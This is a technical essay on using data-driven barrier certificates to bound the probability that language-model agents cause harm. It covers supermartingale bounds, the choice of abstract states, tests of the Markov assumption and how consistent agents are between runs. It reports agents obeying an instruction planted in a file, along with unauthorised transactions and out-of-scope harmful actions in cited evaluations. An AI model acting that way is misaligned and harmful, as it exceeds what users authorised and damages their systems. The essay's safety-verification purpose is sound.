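# Data-driven barrier certificates for language-model agents

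## What a barrier certificate proves, and what is missing for a language-model agent

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a non-negative number to every state of a system. The number is low where the system starts and high wherever harm has occurred. If it rises only slightly per step on average, the system has only a small probability of reaching a harmful state. Control engineers use such functions for robots and other machines whose equations of motion they can write down. A language-model agent is a language model together with the software that feeds it observations and executes its tool calls (commands, searches, emails, payments). It is a black box, meaning that we can run it and watch it but don't know its equations or transition probabilities. A data-driven barrier certificate is a candidate for such agents because it relies on observed behaviour instead of equations.

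Barrier certificates come from control theory. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, studied systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a physical plant under a digital controller. Their barrier certificate is a function that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and never increasing at the points where it equals zero. The function therefore stays at or below zero along every trajectory from a starting state, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. This proves safety without computing the set of states that the system can reach, which nearly all earlier methods for such systems had to do. Systems with random disturbances usually cannot be guaranteed never to become unsafe, so *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) gives an upper bound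 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) treats the worst-case and random settings together.

Some AI safety researchers want bounds of this kind for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. In one of its strongest forms, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. They propose this because testers can search hard for failures and still miss serious ones, so such testing gives no rigorous, quantified guarantee.

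### The agent as a loop

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives an observation, such as a user's request or the output of the last command, and produces an action, such as a tool call. The software executes the action, and the surroundings (a file system, a website, a colleague who answers an email) produce a new observation. The policy is the rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far. It may be random, as when a language model samples its output.

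The usual mathematical description of such a loop is a Markov decision process. In the form that Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use, the policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the state then becomes s′. With a countable set of actions, the two together give the probability of moving from s to s′ in one turn of the loop:

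p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

A certificate therefore applies to an agent in a particular environment. The same language model with different tools, or among different people, has a different p and needs its own certificate.

The full transcript of a run is too unwieldy to serve as the state, so it is usually replaced by an abstract state, which is a short description such as a list of true-or-false facts like "the agent holds production credentials". This introduces the Markov assumption that, given the abstract state and the action, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of what comes next.

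A run causes harm if its state enters the unsafe set U, the set of states that count as harm, at any step from 0 to the horizon T, the number of steps the guarantee covers. An agent that deletes a customer database at step 12 and restores it from a backup at step 20 has caused harm, even though the final state looks fine. The goal is to bound the probability that Xₜ, the state after t steps, is in U for some t ≤ T.

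### The conditions and the bound

For systems that move in discrete steps, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, give the conditions as follows. A function B is a barrier certificate if there are constants λ > 1 and c ≥ 0 such that

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≤ 1 for every starting state x
- B(x) ≥ λ for every state x in the unsafe set
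- E[B(Xₜ₊₁) | Xₜ = x] ≤ B(x) + c for every state x.

The symbol E stands for the average over everything random in one step, which for an agent means both the action that the policy happens to sample and the response of the surroundings. The constant c is the drift allowance, the most by which the barrier's expected value may rise in one step. A single step may raise B by far more than c, provided that the other outcomes possible from the same state make up for it. From the four conditions it follows that

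P(harm within T steps) ≤ (1 + cT)/λ.

*Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) sets the level on the unsafe set to 1 and the starting level to γ, and obtains the bound γ + cT. Dividing B and c by λ converts the form with level λ on the unsafe set into this one.

The derivation is short. Define, for t = 0, 1, …, T,

Mₜ = B(Xₜ) + c(T − t).

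The second term is the part of the drift allowance that the run has not yet used. M is never negative, because B is not and t does not exceed T. In one step the expected value of B rises by at most c while the unused allowance falls by exactly c, so that

E[Mₜ₊₁ | history up to t] ≤ B(Xₜ) + c + c(T − t − 1) = Mₜ.

A quantity that is not expected to rise, given the past, is a supermartingale. The fourth barrier condition depends only on the current state, so we need the Markov assumption to get the line above, which conditions on the whole history. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses the same construction for robots with the sign reversed, starting from a function that is high where the robot is safe.

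The remaining step is Ville's inequality. For any non-negative supermartingale with starting value M₀, the probability of ever reaching a level λ is at most M₀/λ. To see why, suppose we stop the process when it first reaches λ, or at step T if it has not done so by then. The expected value of the stopped process is at most M₀. Runs that reached λ contribute at least λ to that expected value and all other runs contribute at least zero, so λ times the probability of reaching λ by step T is at most M₀, for every T. For example, a gambler who starts with one coin, plays only fair or unfavourable games and cannot go into debt has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever holding a hundred coins.

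Any run that enters U at some step t ≤ T has B(Xₜ) ≥ λ, so Mₜ ≥ λ. The probability of harm is therefore at most M₀/λ, which is at most (1 + cT)/λ because M₀ = B(X₀) + cT ≤ 1 + cT. The argument follows M only until it reaches λ, so the bound doesn't depend on how the agent behaves after the harm.

With λ = 100, c = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is (1 + 0.5)/100, or 1.5%. The starting value contributes one percentage point and the drift contributes half a point. With the same certificate, the bound rises to 2% over 100 steps and 11% over 1,000 steps. At 9,900 steps it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

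### A small example

A made-up agent shows where such numbers could come from. Suppose only three abstract states matter: the agent is working without production credentials (B = 1), it holds them (B = 2), or it has deleted production data (B = 100). At each step without credentials, the agent has a 1% chance of obtaining them and otherwise stays in the same state. At each step with credentials, it has a 50% chance of giving them up and a 0.5% chance of deleting data, and otherwise stays in the same state.

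The expected value of B one step after the first state is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, an increase of exactly the allowed 0.01. One step after the second state, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.495 × 2 + 0.005 × 100 = 1.99, slightly less than the current value of 2. B stays at 100 after a deletion. All four conditions hold with c = 0.01, so the probability of a deletion over 50 steps is at most 1.5%. We can compute the exact probability for a chain this small. It is about 0.47%, so the certificate's bound is correct but roughly three times too high.

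Part of that gap comes from Ville's inequality, which uses nothing about the process except its expected value. Cosner and colleagues replace it with Freedman's inequality, which also uses limits on the variance and on how far one step can overshoot its expected value. They prove that the result is tighter over a range of settings, but their conditions imply a largest overshoot of no more than about 39% of the barrier's height. The made-up agent goes from 2 to 100 in a single tool call. Agents that can do serious damage with one command will often make similarly large jumps, and it is hard to improve on the plain Ville bound for them in this way.

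### Bounds for all time

If c = 0, B is itself a non-negative supermartingale, so the probability of harm is at most 1/λ however long the system runs.

Requiring c = 0 is demanding. Jagtap and colleagues note that it presupposes stability, with noise that vanishes at the system's equilibrium, so they allow c > 0 over a finite horizon. Cosner and colleagues give a simple example in which a normally distributed disturbance pushes the state out of its safe interval with a probability of at least 30% at every step, even under the best possible control, so no all-time guarantee can exist. The made-up agent has the same problem if it runs forever. Its risk per step is small but never goes away, so a deletion is eventually certain, and no B with c = 0 can give a bound below 100%.

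Agents usually stop, which can lower the bound. Suppose the agent without credentials finishes its task with probability 5% per step, and that B = 0 in the finished state, where the agent takes no further action. The expected value of B after one step from the first state is then 0.94 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.96. Neither working state now needs a drift allowance, and the bound is 1% for a run of any length.

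### The missing expectation

Three of the four barrier conditions concern only the function and the sets, so checking them doesn't require running the agent. The fourth requires the expectation over next states. In the example, this came from the figures of 1%, 50% and 0.5%, but nobody has such figures for a real agent. The agent's policy is a neural network. Tool calls can be sampled from it, but its probabilities can't be summed over every tool call it might produce. The environment's response depends on servers, web pages and other people, often with no usable description of any of them. In the terms of Dalrymple and colleagues, it may be possible to write the specification, but the world model is missing.

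Even when a model is available, a certificate's guarantee can lapse after deployment. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that existing certificates depend on a model of the world fixed at design time, which the deployed system's behavior may not match.

Another difficulty is that the drift condition must hold for every state, including those no test has visited. A single reachable state where it fails may be enough to invalidate the proof. Salamati and colleagues address both problems for machines with unknown equations. They replace the expectation with averages over sampled next states and check a finite sample of states instead of all of them, which requires further assumptions.

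### Three kinds of access

"Sampling" an agent can mean quite different things, and a proof that relies on one kind of access may fail with another.

Passive logs record what an agent did in use. The tester doesn't choose the tasks or the states, and can't rerun the agent from a given point to see what else might have happened. Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that works under this restriction, using only a single stream of successive states.

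Full rollouts, which are complete runs of the agent on one task, give the tester more control. The tester samples the tasks, resets the environment between runs, and repeats as often as the budget allows. But the states visited during a run still depend on the agent, and it may rarely reach the dangerous ones.

With restart access, the tester can put the system into any chosen state, let it take one step, and repeat this from the same state. Salamati and colleagues assume this access and collect pairs of a state and its successor by starting the system in that state. They draw several successors per state to estimate the expectation there.

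Restart access can greatly reduce the number of steps a tester has to run. The original version of the made-up agent, without the finishing rule, holds credentials for an average of 0.93 steps in a 50-step rollout. To observe a thousand of its moves in that state, a tester needs about 1,070 rollouts, or nearly 54,000 steps. With restart access, a thousand steps are enough. In either case, only about five of the thousand moves would be deletions, and the estimate of the expected value depends heavily on those five.

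Restarting an agent is also harder than restarting a simulated robot. The tester has to restore the transcript, the files and the state of every outside service. A virtual machine snapshot can restore the files, but the tester can't undo an email that a real person has already read. Many different transcripts also match the same abstract state, so the tester must decide which of them to restore and how often. Readers of a certificate built on restarts should ask how the restarts were done.

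### Risk bound and confidence

When the transition probabilities are known, as in the example, the bound holds. A certificate built from samples has a second probability, the probability that its bound holds, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

The risk bound ρ is the certified upper limit on the probability that a run of the agent reaches the unsafe set within the horizon. The confidence 1 − β is the probability, over the random draw of the data, that this bound is true. Salamati and colleagues explain that if one repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with a fresh data set, at most a fraction β of the repetitions would produce a false bound.

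Suppose a developer reports ρ = 1.5% with 99% confidence. If the bound is true, at most 15 runs in 1,000 will reach harm on average. If a hundred laboratories repeated the certification, each with its own data, at most one on average would report a false bound. The 99% doesn't limit how far the true rate of harm could exceed a false bound, so the agent could cause harm in 2% of its runs or in 40%. The confidence level also accounts only for chance in sampling the data, so it offers no protection if the testers sampled the wrong tasks.

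More data can raise the confidence and tighten a risk bound that was loose because the sample was too small, but it cannot make the agent safer. If an agent causes harm in 1% of its runs, a risk bound of 0.5% is false however large the sample is.

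## Choosing the state, the unsafe set and the time step

Before collecting data, a certifier has to decide what counts as a state, which states are unsafe and how much happens in one step. A poor choice can make the final bound false, and collecting more samples will not correct the error.

### The full transcript as the state

The full transcript is the state that best fits the Markov assumption. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (2026) describes a model that acts on its available tools, its system prompt and the whole dialogue so far, with each step appending the model's output and the environment's reply. This state contains the run's whole history, so the assumption holds almost by definition. If an agent carries notes from one task to the next, the state must also include that stored memory. *EvoMemBench* (2026) models such agents, whose actions depend on both the memory and the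 current history.

A tester needs many visits to a state to estimate what happens next. If the state is the whole transcript, no run visits the same state twice, because the transcript grows at every step, and different runs soon diverge. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) replaced every message in public agent logs with a label for its kind, such as "search" or "edit", which discards nearly all of the text. Most of the held-out test runs still had a sequence of labels that never occurred in the training runs. On 1,600 training runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, a standard algorithm for merging similar histories still had 59,510 states when it ran out of time, whereas 25 states are enough if the state is only the last label.

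Those 25 states lose information, and Cho and colleagues measured how much. Without any context, the average uncertainty about SWE-agent's next label is 2.16 bits. It falls to 1.06 bits given the last label, 0.80 given the last two and 0.79 given the last three. If the last label satisfied the Markov assumption, adding the one before it would not reduce the uncertainty. Two labels look nearly sufficient on this measure, but rare events hardly affect it because it is an average. Suppose an agent deletes data in 0.5% of its moves from some state, and the earlier history fully determines when. Leaving out that history would raise the uncertainty in that state by only about 0.045 bits.

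### What each kind of abstract state loses

The most common replacement for the transcript is a list of true-or-false facts. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) uses facts such as "holds write capability" and "inside a protected directory". Ten facts give at most 1,024 states, and many of them may never occur. Engineers can see what each state means and say directly which states are unsafe.

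A list of facts leaves out anything that nobody thought to include. Some facts are also harder to establish than others. Software can read a file permission exactly, but a fact like "the customer has agreed to the refund" requires a judgement that may be wrong. *World State Generator* (2026) relies on such judgements, because each of its states is a condition in ordinary language that the system must evaluate as true or false against the world.

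Baheri and Wei apply the Markov assumption only to how the environment responds to an action. Their bound assumes the worst permitted action in every state, so the model may base its choice on anything in the transcript. A barrier certificate for one particular agent averages over the actions that the agent actually picks, so it also requires the agent's choice of action to depend only on the abstract state.

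Language models easily break this stronger condition. In Baheri and Wei's file-system sandbox, one model did harm in 31 of the 39 runs in which a file contained a planted instruction, and in none of the others. Their abstract state doesn't record whether the agent has read such an instruction. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that whether a model showed a given behaviour in a conversation depended most on whether it had done so in the previous turn, but also on earlier turns. A certifier can add facts to the state that the policy responds to, such as "has read text from an outside source", or require the drift condition to hold for every permitted action.

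With text embeddings, no one has to choose facts by hand. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that converts each step of a run into a list of numbers and groups similar steps into clusters, which serve as the states. The numbers can come from simple rules (based on the type of tool or an error code, for example) or from an embedding of the agent's written reasoning.

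With embeddings, the certifier no longer chooses which differences separate one state from another. "Delete the staging database" and "delete the production database" are almost the same sentence, so a clustering method may well put them in one state. Clusters also aren't defined by harm, so the certifier still has to define the unsafe set some other way. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the rule-based numbers and controlled or synthetic runs in its experiments, so it provides no evidence that embedding clusters satisfy the Markov assumption for real agents.

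Hidden activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the transcript, have also served as the state for trained barriers. They are closer than the other two to what the policy responds to, but they contain nothing about the world that the transcript hasn't revealed. If a colleague changes a file's permissions, the activations don't reflect this until a tool call returns an error. The certifier also needs access to the model's internals and has to start again when the developer replaces the model. The activations at one position in the text don't even give the model's full state, because the model also uses those at earlier positions to write the next word.

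For harm done through tool calls, facts are usually the best of the three. They can describe both the world and the conversation, and an engineer can find and add a missing fact.

### Token, turn or tool call

The time step determines the horizon T, and therefore how much drift per step a certificate can allow. The smallest possible step is one token, the word or part of a word that a language model writes at a time. If an agent writes 200 tokens per tool call, a horizon of 50 calls becomes 10,000 steps. To keep the total drift cT at 0.5, the allowance c must fall from 0.01 to 0.00005. The state must also include the partly written command, since a deletion command may end with the path of a temporary folder or of a production database. Nearly all token steps change nothing outside the model, so they make sense mainly when the text itself is harmful and a filter has to stop it partway through.

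*Old Habits Die Hard* uses a dialogue turn, which consists of a user's message and the agent's whole reply, as its time step. This suits a chatbot, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls before it replies. A filter that acts only between turns would be too late to stop any of them, and a certifier who looks only at the state after each turn would miss damage that the agent caused and then repaired within the turn.

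The tool call is a better time step for most agents, because it is where the model's output starts to affect the world. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses this step in a monitor that suspends each proposed call, works out the state it would lead to, and then allows or blocks it. Baheri and Wei also count executed calls as steps. In their setup, a blocked proposal changes nothing and doesn't use up any of the horizon.

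Tool calls vary in how much they do, though. An agent can write a script with hundreds of commands and run it in a single call, which makes large jumps in the barrier's value more likely. The same tool can also do different things depending on its arguments. Baheri and Wei therefore allow "delete in a protected folder" and "delete elsewhere" to be separate actions, and require any other relevant difference to appear in the abstract state. Messages to people also have to count as tool calls, or an agent could leak a password in its final answer without that counting as a step.

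### Harm that a log records exactly

The simplest unsafe set consists of states in which the agent has executed a forbidden tool call. The log contains the call and its arguments, so software can detect it without error and set a flag that stays true for the rest of the run. Baheri and Wei treat irreversible calls this way. An unsafe state can also be defined by a combination of facts. In *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025), for example, a household robot is unsafe if a fork is in the microwave and the microwave is on.

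Deciding which calls are irreversible is less exact. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) built a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models. The label derived from the tool's own description differed from the one in their draft registry for 118 (about a quarter) of the 481 tools they could compare. In experiments with files and databases, they found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and on what changed afterwards.

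*POLAR* (2026) also makes some of its reversibility ratings depend on the current state. An everyday example is an order that a customer can cancel until it ships. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always undo changes to an agent's context by truncating it, but changes to the outside world may be permanent.

A certificate can therefore be exact about the event "the agent executed a call on this list", but somebody has to write the list. Including a doubtful call may make the bound higher than necessary, while the bound doesn't cover any harmful call left off the list.

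### Harm that a classifier has to recognise

Deception, harassment and bad medical advice have no distinctive tool call. To include them in the unsafe set, a certifier needs a classifier that judges from the text whether harm has occurred. The certificate then bounds the probability that the classifier flags a run, which is different from the probability of harm.

Suppose the certified risk bound is 1.5%, so that the classifier flags at most 150 of 10,000 runs on average. If it recognises only 80% of harmful runs, those 150 flags are compatible with about 188 harmful runs, or 1.9%. In general, if the classifier misses a fraction m of harmful runs and the certified bound on flags is ρ,

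P(harm within T steps) ≤ ρ/(1 − m).

The bound on harm is 3% when m = 50% and 15% when m = 90%. False alarms have a milder effect, because they raise the number of flags, and therefore the bound, but the bound still holds.

The miss rate is also estimated from a sample. If the classifier flags all of 50 runs known to be harmful, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5.8% of such runs. Allowing for those misses raises the bound from 1.5% to 1.6%. If the original certificate had 99% confidence, both statements hold with at least 94% confidence, because the chance that either is wrong is at most 1% plus 5%.

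This calculation assumes that the 50 runs resemble the harm the agent would cause in use. A classifier that recognises crude threats may miss polite manipulation. For that kind of harm, m would then be close to 100%, and the certificate would give almost no protection.

### Testing the Markov assumption on logs

Once the state and the step are fixed, logs can reveal some failures of the Markov assumption. Baheri and Wei call all logged steps with the same abstract state and action a row, and they group the steps in each row by the abstract state immediately before. If the assumption holds, the next state has the same probabilities in every group within a row. They check this with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit separate probabilities for each group and one shared set. Because they test many rows, they hold the expected share of false alarms among the rejected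 rows at 5%.

They also use the L1 distance to measure the size of the differences. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 for identical sets to 2 for sets with no outcome in common. The measured η is the largest such distance between groups in any tested row. For comparison, they shuffle the group labels within each row many times and report the 95th percentile of the results.

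They ran the test in two environments of their own. In the first, an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid and slips with probability 0.16. The second is the file-system sandbox, whose abstract state records whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for its task and whether it has issued a destructive call. They then removed confirmation from this state to check whether the test would detect the omission.

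| Environment | Steps sorted by | Rows tested | Rows rejected | Measured η | Shuffled η, 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | previous state | 160 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.169 |
| Grid | previous state and action | 0 | – | – | – |
| Sandbox, all facts | previous state | 15 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.201 |
| Sandbox, all facts | previous state and action | 16 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.506 |
| Sandbox, confirmation deleted | previous state | 7 | 4 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
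| Sandbox, confirmation deleted | previous state and action | 7 | 2 | 0.630 | 0.374 |

With the full set of facts, the test rejected none of the 160 rows on the grid and none of the 15 in the sandbox. With the confirmation fact deleted, it rejected 4 of 7. The test can therefore detect a missing fact, at least when the fact matters as much as this one.

Also grouping the data by the previous action makes each group more specific but smaller. On the grid, no row had enough data left to test. In the sandbox without the confirmation fact, the measured η rose to 0.63 and the number of rejected rows fell from four to two.

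### Why a passed test proves little

Baheri and Wei say that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one". It covers only rows that the logs contain, and the logs of a well-behaved agent contain few dangerous ones. It also looks back only one step. Suppose a server locks an account after three failed logins, and the abstract state records only "logged out". Whether the next attempt can succeed depends on the number of earlier failures. But from the second attempt on, the previous state is always "logged out", so the test puts the second and fourth attempts in the same group, even though the account is locked by the fourth.

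The choice of test also matters. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks a fitted chain partly by comparing the predicted and observed times to success. The paper also generates 15 data sets in which the next state depends on the last two states. The time-to-success check accepted the chain on all 15, but a direct comparison with a model that uses the last two states rejected it on all 15. Neither check looks specifically for dependence on events further back.

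After a failed test, an engineer can keep adding facts to the abstract state until the test passes. The state then depends on the data, and Baheri and Wei's proof doesn't cover certification with the same logs. They recommend developing the state on one set of logs and certifying the agent on another.

### The price of residual history dependence

Since no test can establish the Markov assumption, Baheri and Wei prove what a limited violation would cost. Take any two histories that the agent could reach and that share the same abstract state, and let it take the same action after each. Suppose that the probabilities of the next abstract state then never differ by more than η in L1 distance, and that the certifier has listed every state that could follow. With the same confidence as before, the probability of harm is at most

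certified bound + Tη/2.

This is because one probability distribution can be turned into another at distance η by moving at most η/2 of the probability between outcomes. In the worst case, all the probability that is moved goes from outcomes that are certainly safe to outcomes that certainly end in harm. This adds at most η/2 to the risk at each step, and so at most Tη/2 over T steps.

The same increase applies to the bound from a barrier certificate. Capping the barrier at λ, its level on the unsafe set, preserves all four conditions. Moving η/2 of the probability then raises the barrier's expected value by at most λη/2, so the drift allowance grows from c to c + λη/2 and the bound (1 + cT)/λ grows by Tη/2. η must include differences in which action the policy picks, unless the drift condition already holds for every permitted action.

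Baheri and Wei's sandbox has a horizon of 10 calls and a risk budget of 0.05. The measured η of 0.08 adds 10 × 0.08/2 = 0.4 to the certified bound, which is eight times the budget. Even if the certified bound were zero, η would have to be 0.01 or less to stay within the budget. For a row with only two possible outcomes, the inequality Baheri and Wei use for their estimates requires about 74,000 observations to get within 0.01 of the true probabilities with 95% confidence. Over 50 steps, η would have to be 0.0002 or less to add no more than half a percentage point.

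The figure of 0.4 is a worst case because it assumes that every step moves probability straight from safety to certain harm. A shield or the environment may make that impossible in most states. Baheri and Wei's theorem also gives a tighter version, in which the certifier repeats the risk calculation with η added to the uncertainty of every row. States from which harm is unlikely then add much less.

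The measured η is also the wrong quantity to put into the formula, because the theorem requires the largest difference over all histories the agent could reach. The measurement covers only the rows and previous states in the logs, so it can be too small. Chance differences between groups can also make it too large. On the grid, the true η is zero by construction, but the measured value was 0.14. The 0.4 therefore shows how sensitive the certificate is, but adding it to the certified risk does not give a guarantee.

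The certifier has to declare a value of η and justify it. For a file system, the code may show that a call's outcome depends only on the path and the permissions, which would support a value near zero. Such an argument is much harder to make for an agent that negotiates with people by email.

### Whether one layer of abstraction is enough

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues doubt that any single abstract state can support a safety guarantee. In their position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), they argue that safety depends on three kinds of information that become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. Before the robot starts, a checker can establish whether its plan respects the residents' rest hours. Only sensor data can show that one of the rooms is closed for a clinical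 procedure. The robot can tell that it is about to bump into someone in the corridor only while it is moving.

They propose a separately certified layer for each stage. If the layers satisfy their requirements with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the whole system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, so three layers at 99% give at least 97%. Their main proposition is that any design with fewer than three certified stages either fails one of their requirements or "implicitly reconstruct[s]" the three stages inside a single component. They also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, though they accept that this is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it.

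A list of facts that software updates after every tool call can include what the user authorised, what the agent has found out about the world and what it has done so far. This is one abstract state with one certificate, and the second half of the proposition allows it as a reconstruction of the three stages. Bensalem and colleagues say they don't claim that single-layer certification is logically impossible. They object to hidden stages because outsiders cannot audit them or estimate their failure rates separately, which is a reasonable concern but doesn't make the overall bound false.

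Their proof also concerns a harder task than the one a barrier certificate performs. It shows that a checker without sensor data cannot decide whether a particular run will meet the required conditions, whereas a barrier certificate only bounds the proportion of runs that end in harm, averaged over the situations the agent may meet. This average relies on assumptions about the world that may fail after deployment, as Bensalem and colleagues would point out. But their own probabilities also have to come from data, and they describe their bounds as a target for certification that nobody can yet deploy. The third layer, which limits speed, force and collisions, is also mostly irrelevant to an agent that only edits files.

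Their argument is more useful as advice on which facts to include. The same deletion can be routine maintenance or a disaster, depending on whether the user asked for it, and the tool call alone doesn't show which. Baheri and Wei's confirmation fact records this authorisation, and removing it made their test fail. In a real deployment, a language model might have to infer from a conversation whether the user has agreed. Each time it gets this wrong, the abstract state misdescribes the agent's situation, and the Markov assumption can fail much as it did when the fact was missing.

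## Checking whether the agent's behaviour is stable enough to sample

Once a certifier has chosen the state, the unsafe set and the time step, they can start collecting runs. The certificate's confidence level is a probability over the random draw of these runs, and the usual proofs hold only if the runs are independent and all come from the distribution that the agent will meet in use. Independence means that the outcome of one run doesn't change the probabilities in any other.

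*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes each run as two random draws, first of a task from the population of tasks and then of one of the agent's possible behaviours on that task. The distribution of runs therefore depends on the model, its settings, the software around it and the mix of tasks. A change in any of these can make earlier samples useless.

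### Variation between runs of the same task

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Two common measures of this are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Both measure success rather than harm, but researchers have far more data on success.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 software-repair tasks, using two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The overall success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten repetitions. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three repetitions of 107 planning and optimisation tasks with a single agent.

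| Source | Model | Attempts per task | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 44% | 13% |

Stronger models tend to vary less. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the root cause of faults in three passes over the same cases. The weaker model solved 32–36% of cases in some passes but not in others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger one. But even the leading models of late 2026 are far from consistent on hard tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) had agents reconstruct circuits by experimenting on their pins. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each attempted the same task twice, their scores changed by 7 to 16 points on average between attempts.

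Agents are more consistent in which tools they choose than in the arguments they pass to them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. The average consistency score was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools but 0.69 for the arguments. If the states used for certification depend on arguments, they are likely to vary more between runs than the tool names alone would show.

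### Why randomness is not itself a problem

Arguably, none of this variation is an obstacle to sampling. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but anyone can easily estimate how often the coin lands heads, because the tosses are independent and the coin stays the same. Milletarì and Kundu make the same point about agents: when a task is repeated, the outcome varies randomly but its probability stays the same. The drift condition of a barrier certificate also averages over everything random in a step, so it doesn't require a predictable policy.

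This objection is correct, and the results of Bjarnason and colleagues are consistent with it. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between repetitions. If the attempts were independent and the probabilities of success never changed, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.314 × 0.686/500), or 2.1 points, and lower if some tasks were harder than others. The observed spread is therefore no evidence against a fixed distribution, though it doesn't prove that the distribution was fixed.

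In the same study, DeepSWE-preview succeeded on 34.4% of its attempts in the scaffold that the table covers. If it had that chance on every task, it would solve only about 0.5% of the tasks in all five attempts. It solved 15.5% of them in all five, so some tasks must be easy for it and others nearly impossible. A certifier therefore learns much less about the agent in general from twenty attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of twenty tasks.

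### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not necessarily make an agent's behaviour repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable one. Bjarnason and colleagues still saw one agent's success rate range from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero. They attribute such variation to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing, hardware differences and the way servers batch requests. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the small differences then grow into different strategies.

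*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect on the probabilities of individual tokens, using several graphics processors and batch sizes. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 changed significantly. The rate of a rare harm can still shift, because the harm may follow from an earlier choice between two almost equally likely tokens. On a shared service, batch sizes may also depend on how busy the servers are, so a certifier should spread the runs over different hours and days.

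Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's average performance. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A certificate built from runs at temperature 0 would not cover the agent at temperature 1.

### Changes of version

Companies often use a model through an endpoint, an internet address where a provider answers requests, and usually can't see whether the model behind it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints for more than four months. The monitoring flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (15%). Of these changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. One provider replied that it makes changes regularly.

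*Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that the provider doesn't link to a named version and a date. The model's weights may stay the same while the provider, for example, replaces a safety classifier or changes the rules that route requests to different models. One of the paper's criteria for a safety evaluation is that it names a permanent identifier for the exact version tested. The certifier must still ensure that the deployed agent keeps using that version.

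A model can change while its public name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched. OpenAI published the card on September 3 and by September 22 had added information about two more GPT-6 models and updated some of its alignment tests. At that pace, a certifier who needs several months may end up certifying a version that the developer has already replaced.

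### Changes of prompt, tools and model

Developers also change agents openly, and the effects can be large. With the same weights and temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one of the two scaffolds Bjarnason and colleagues used and 34.9% in the other.

Instructions can affect harm just as strongly. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%. The card also describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Astra took harmful out-of-scope actions in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the task description was more explicit about what was out of bounds.

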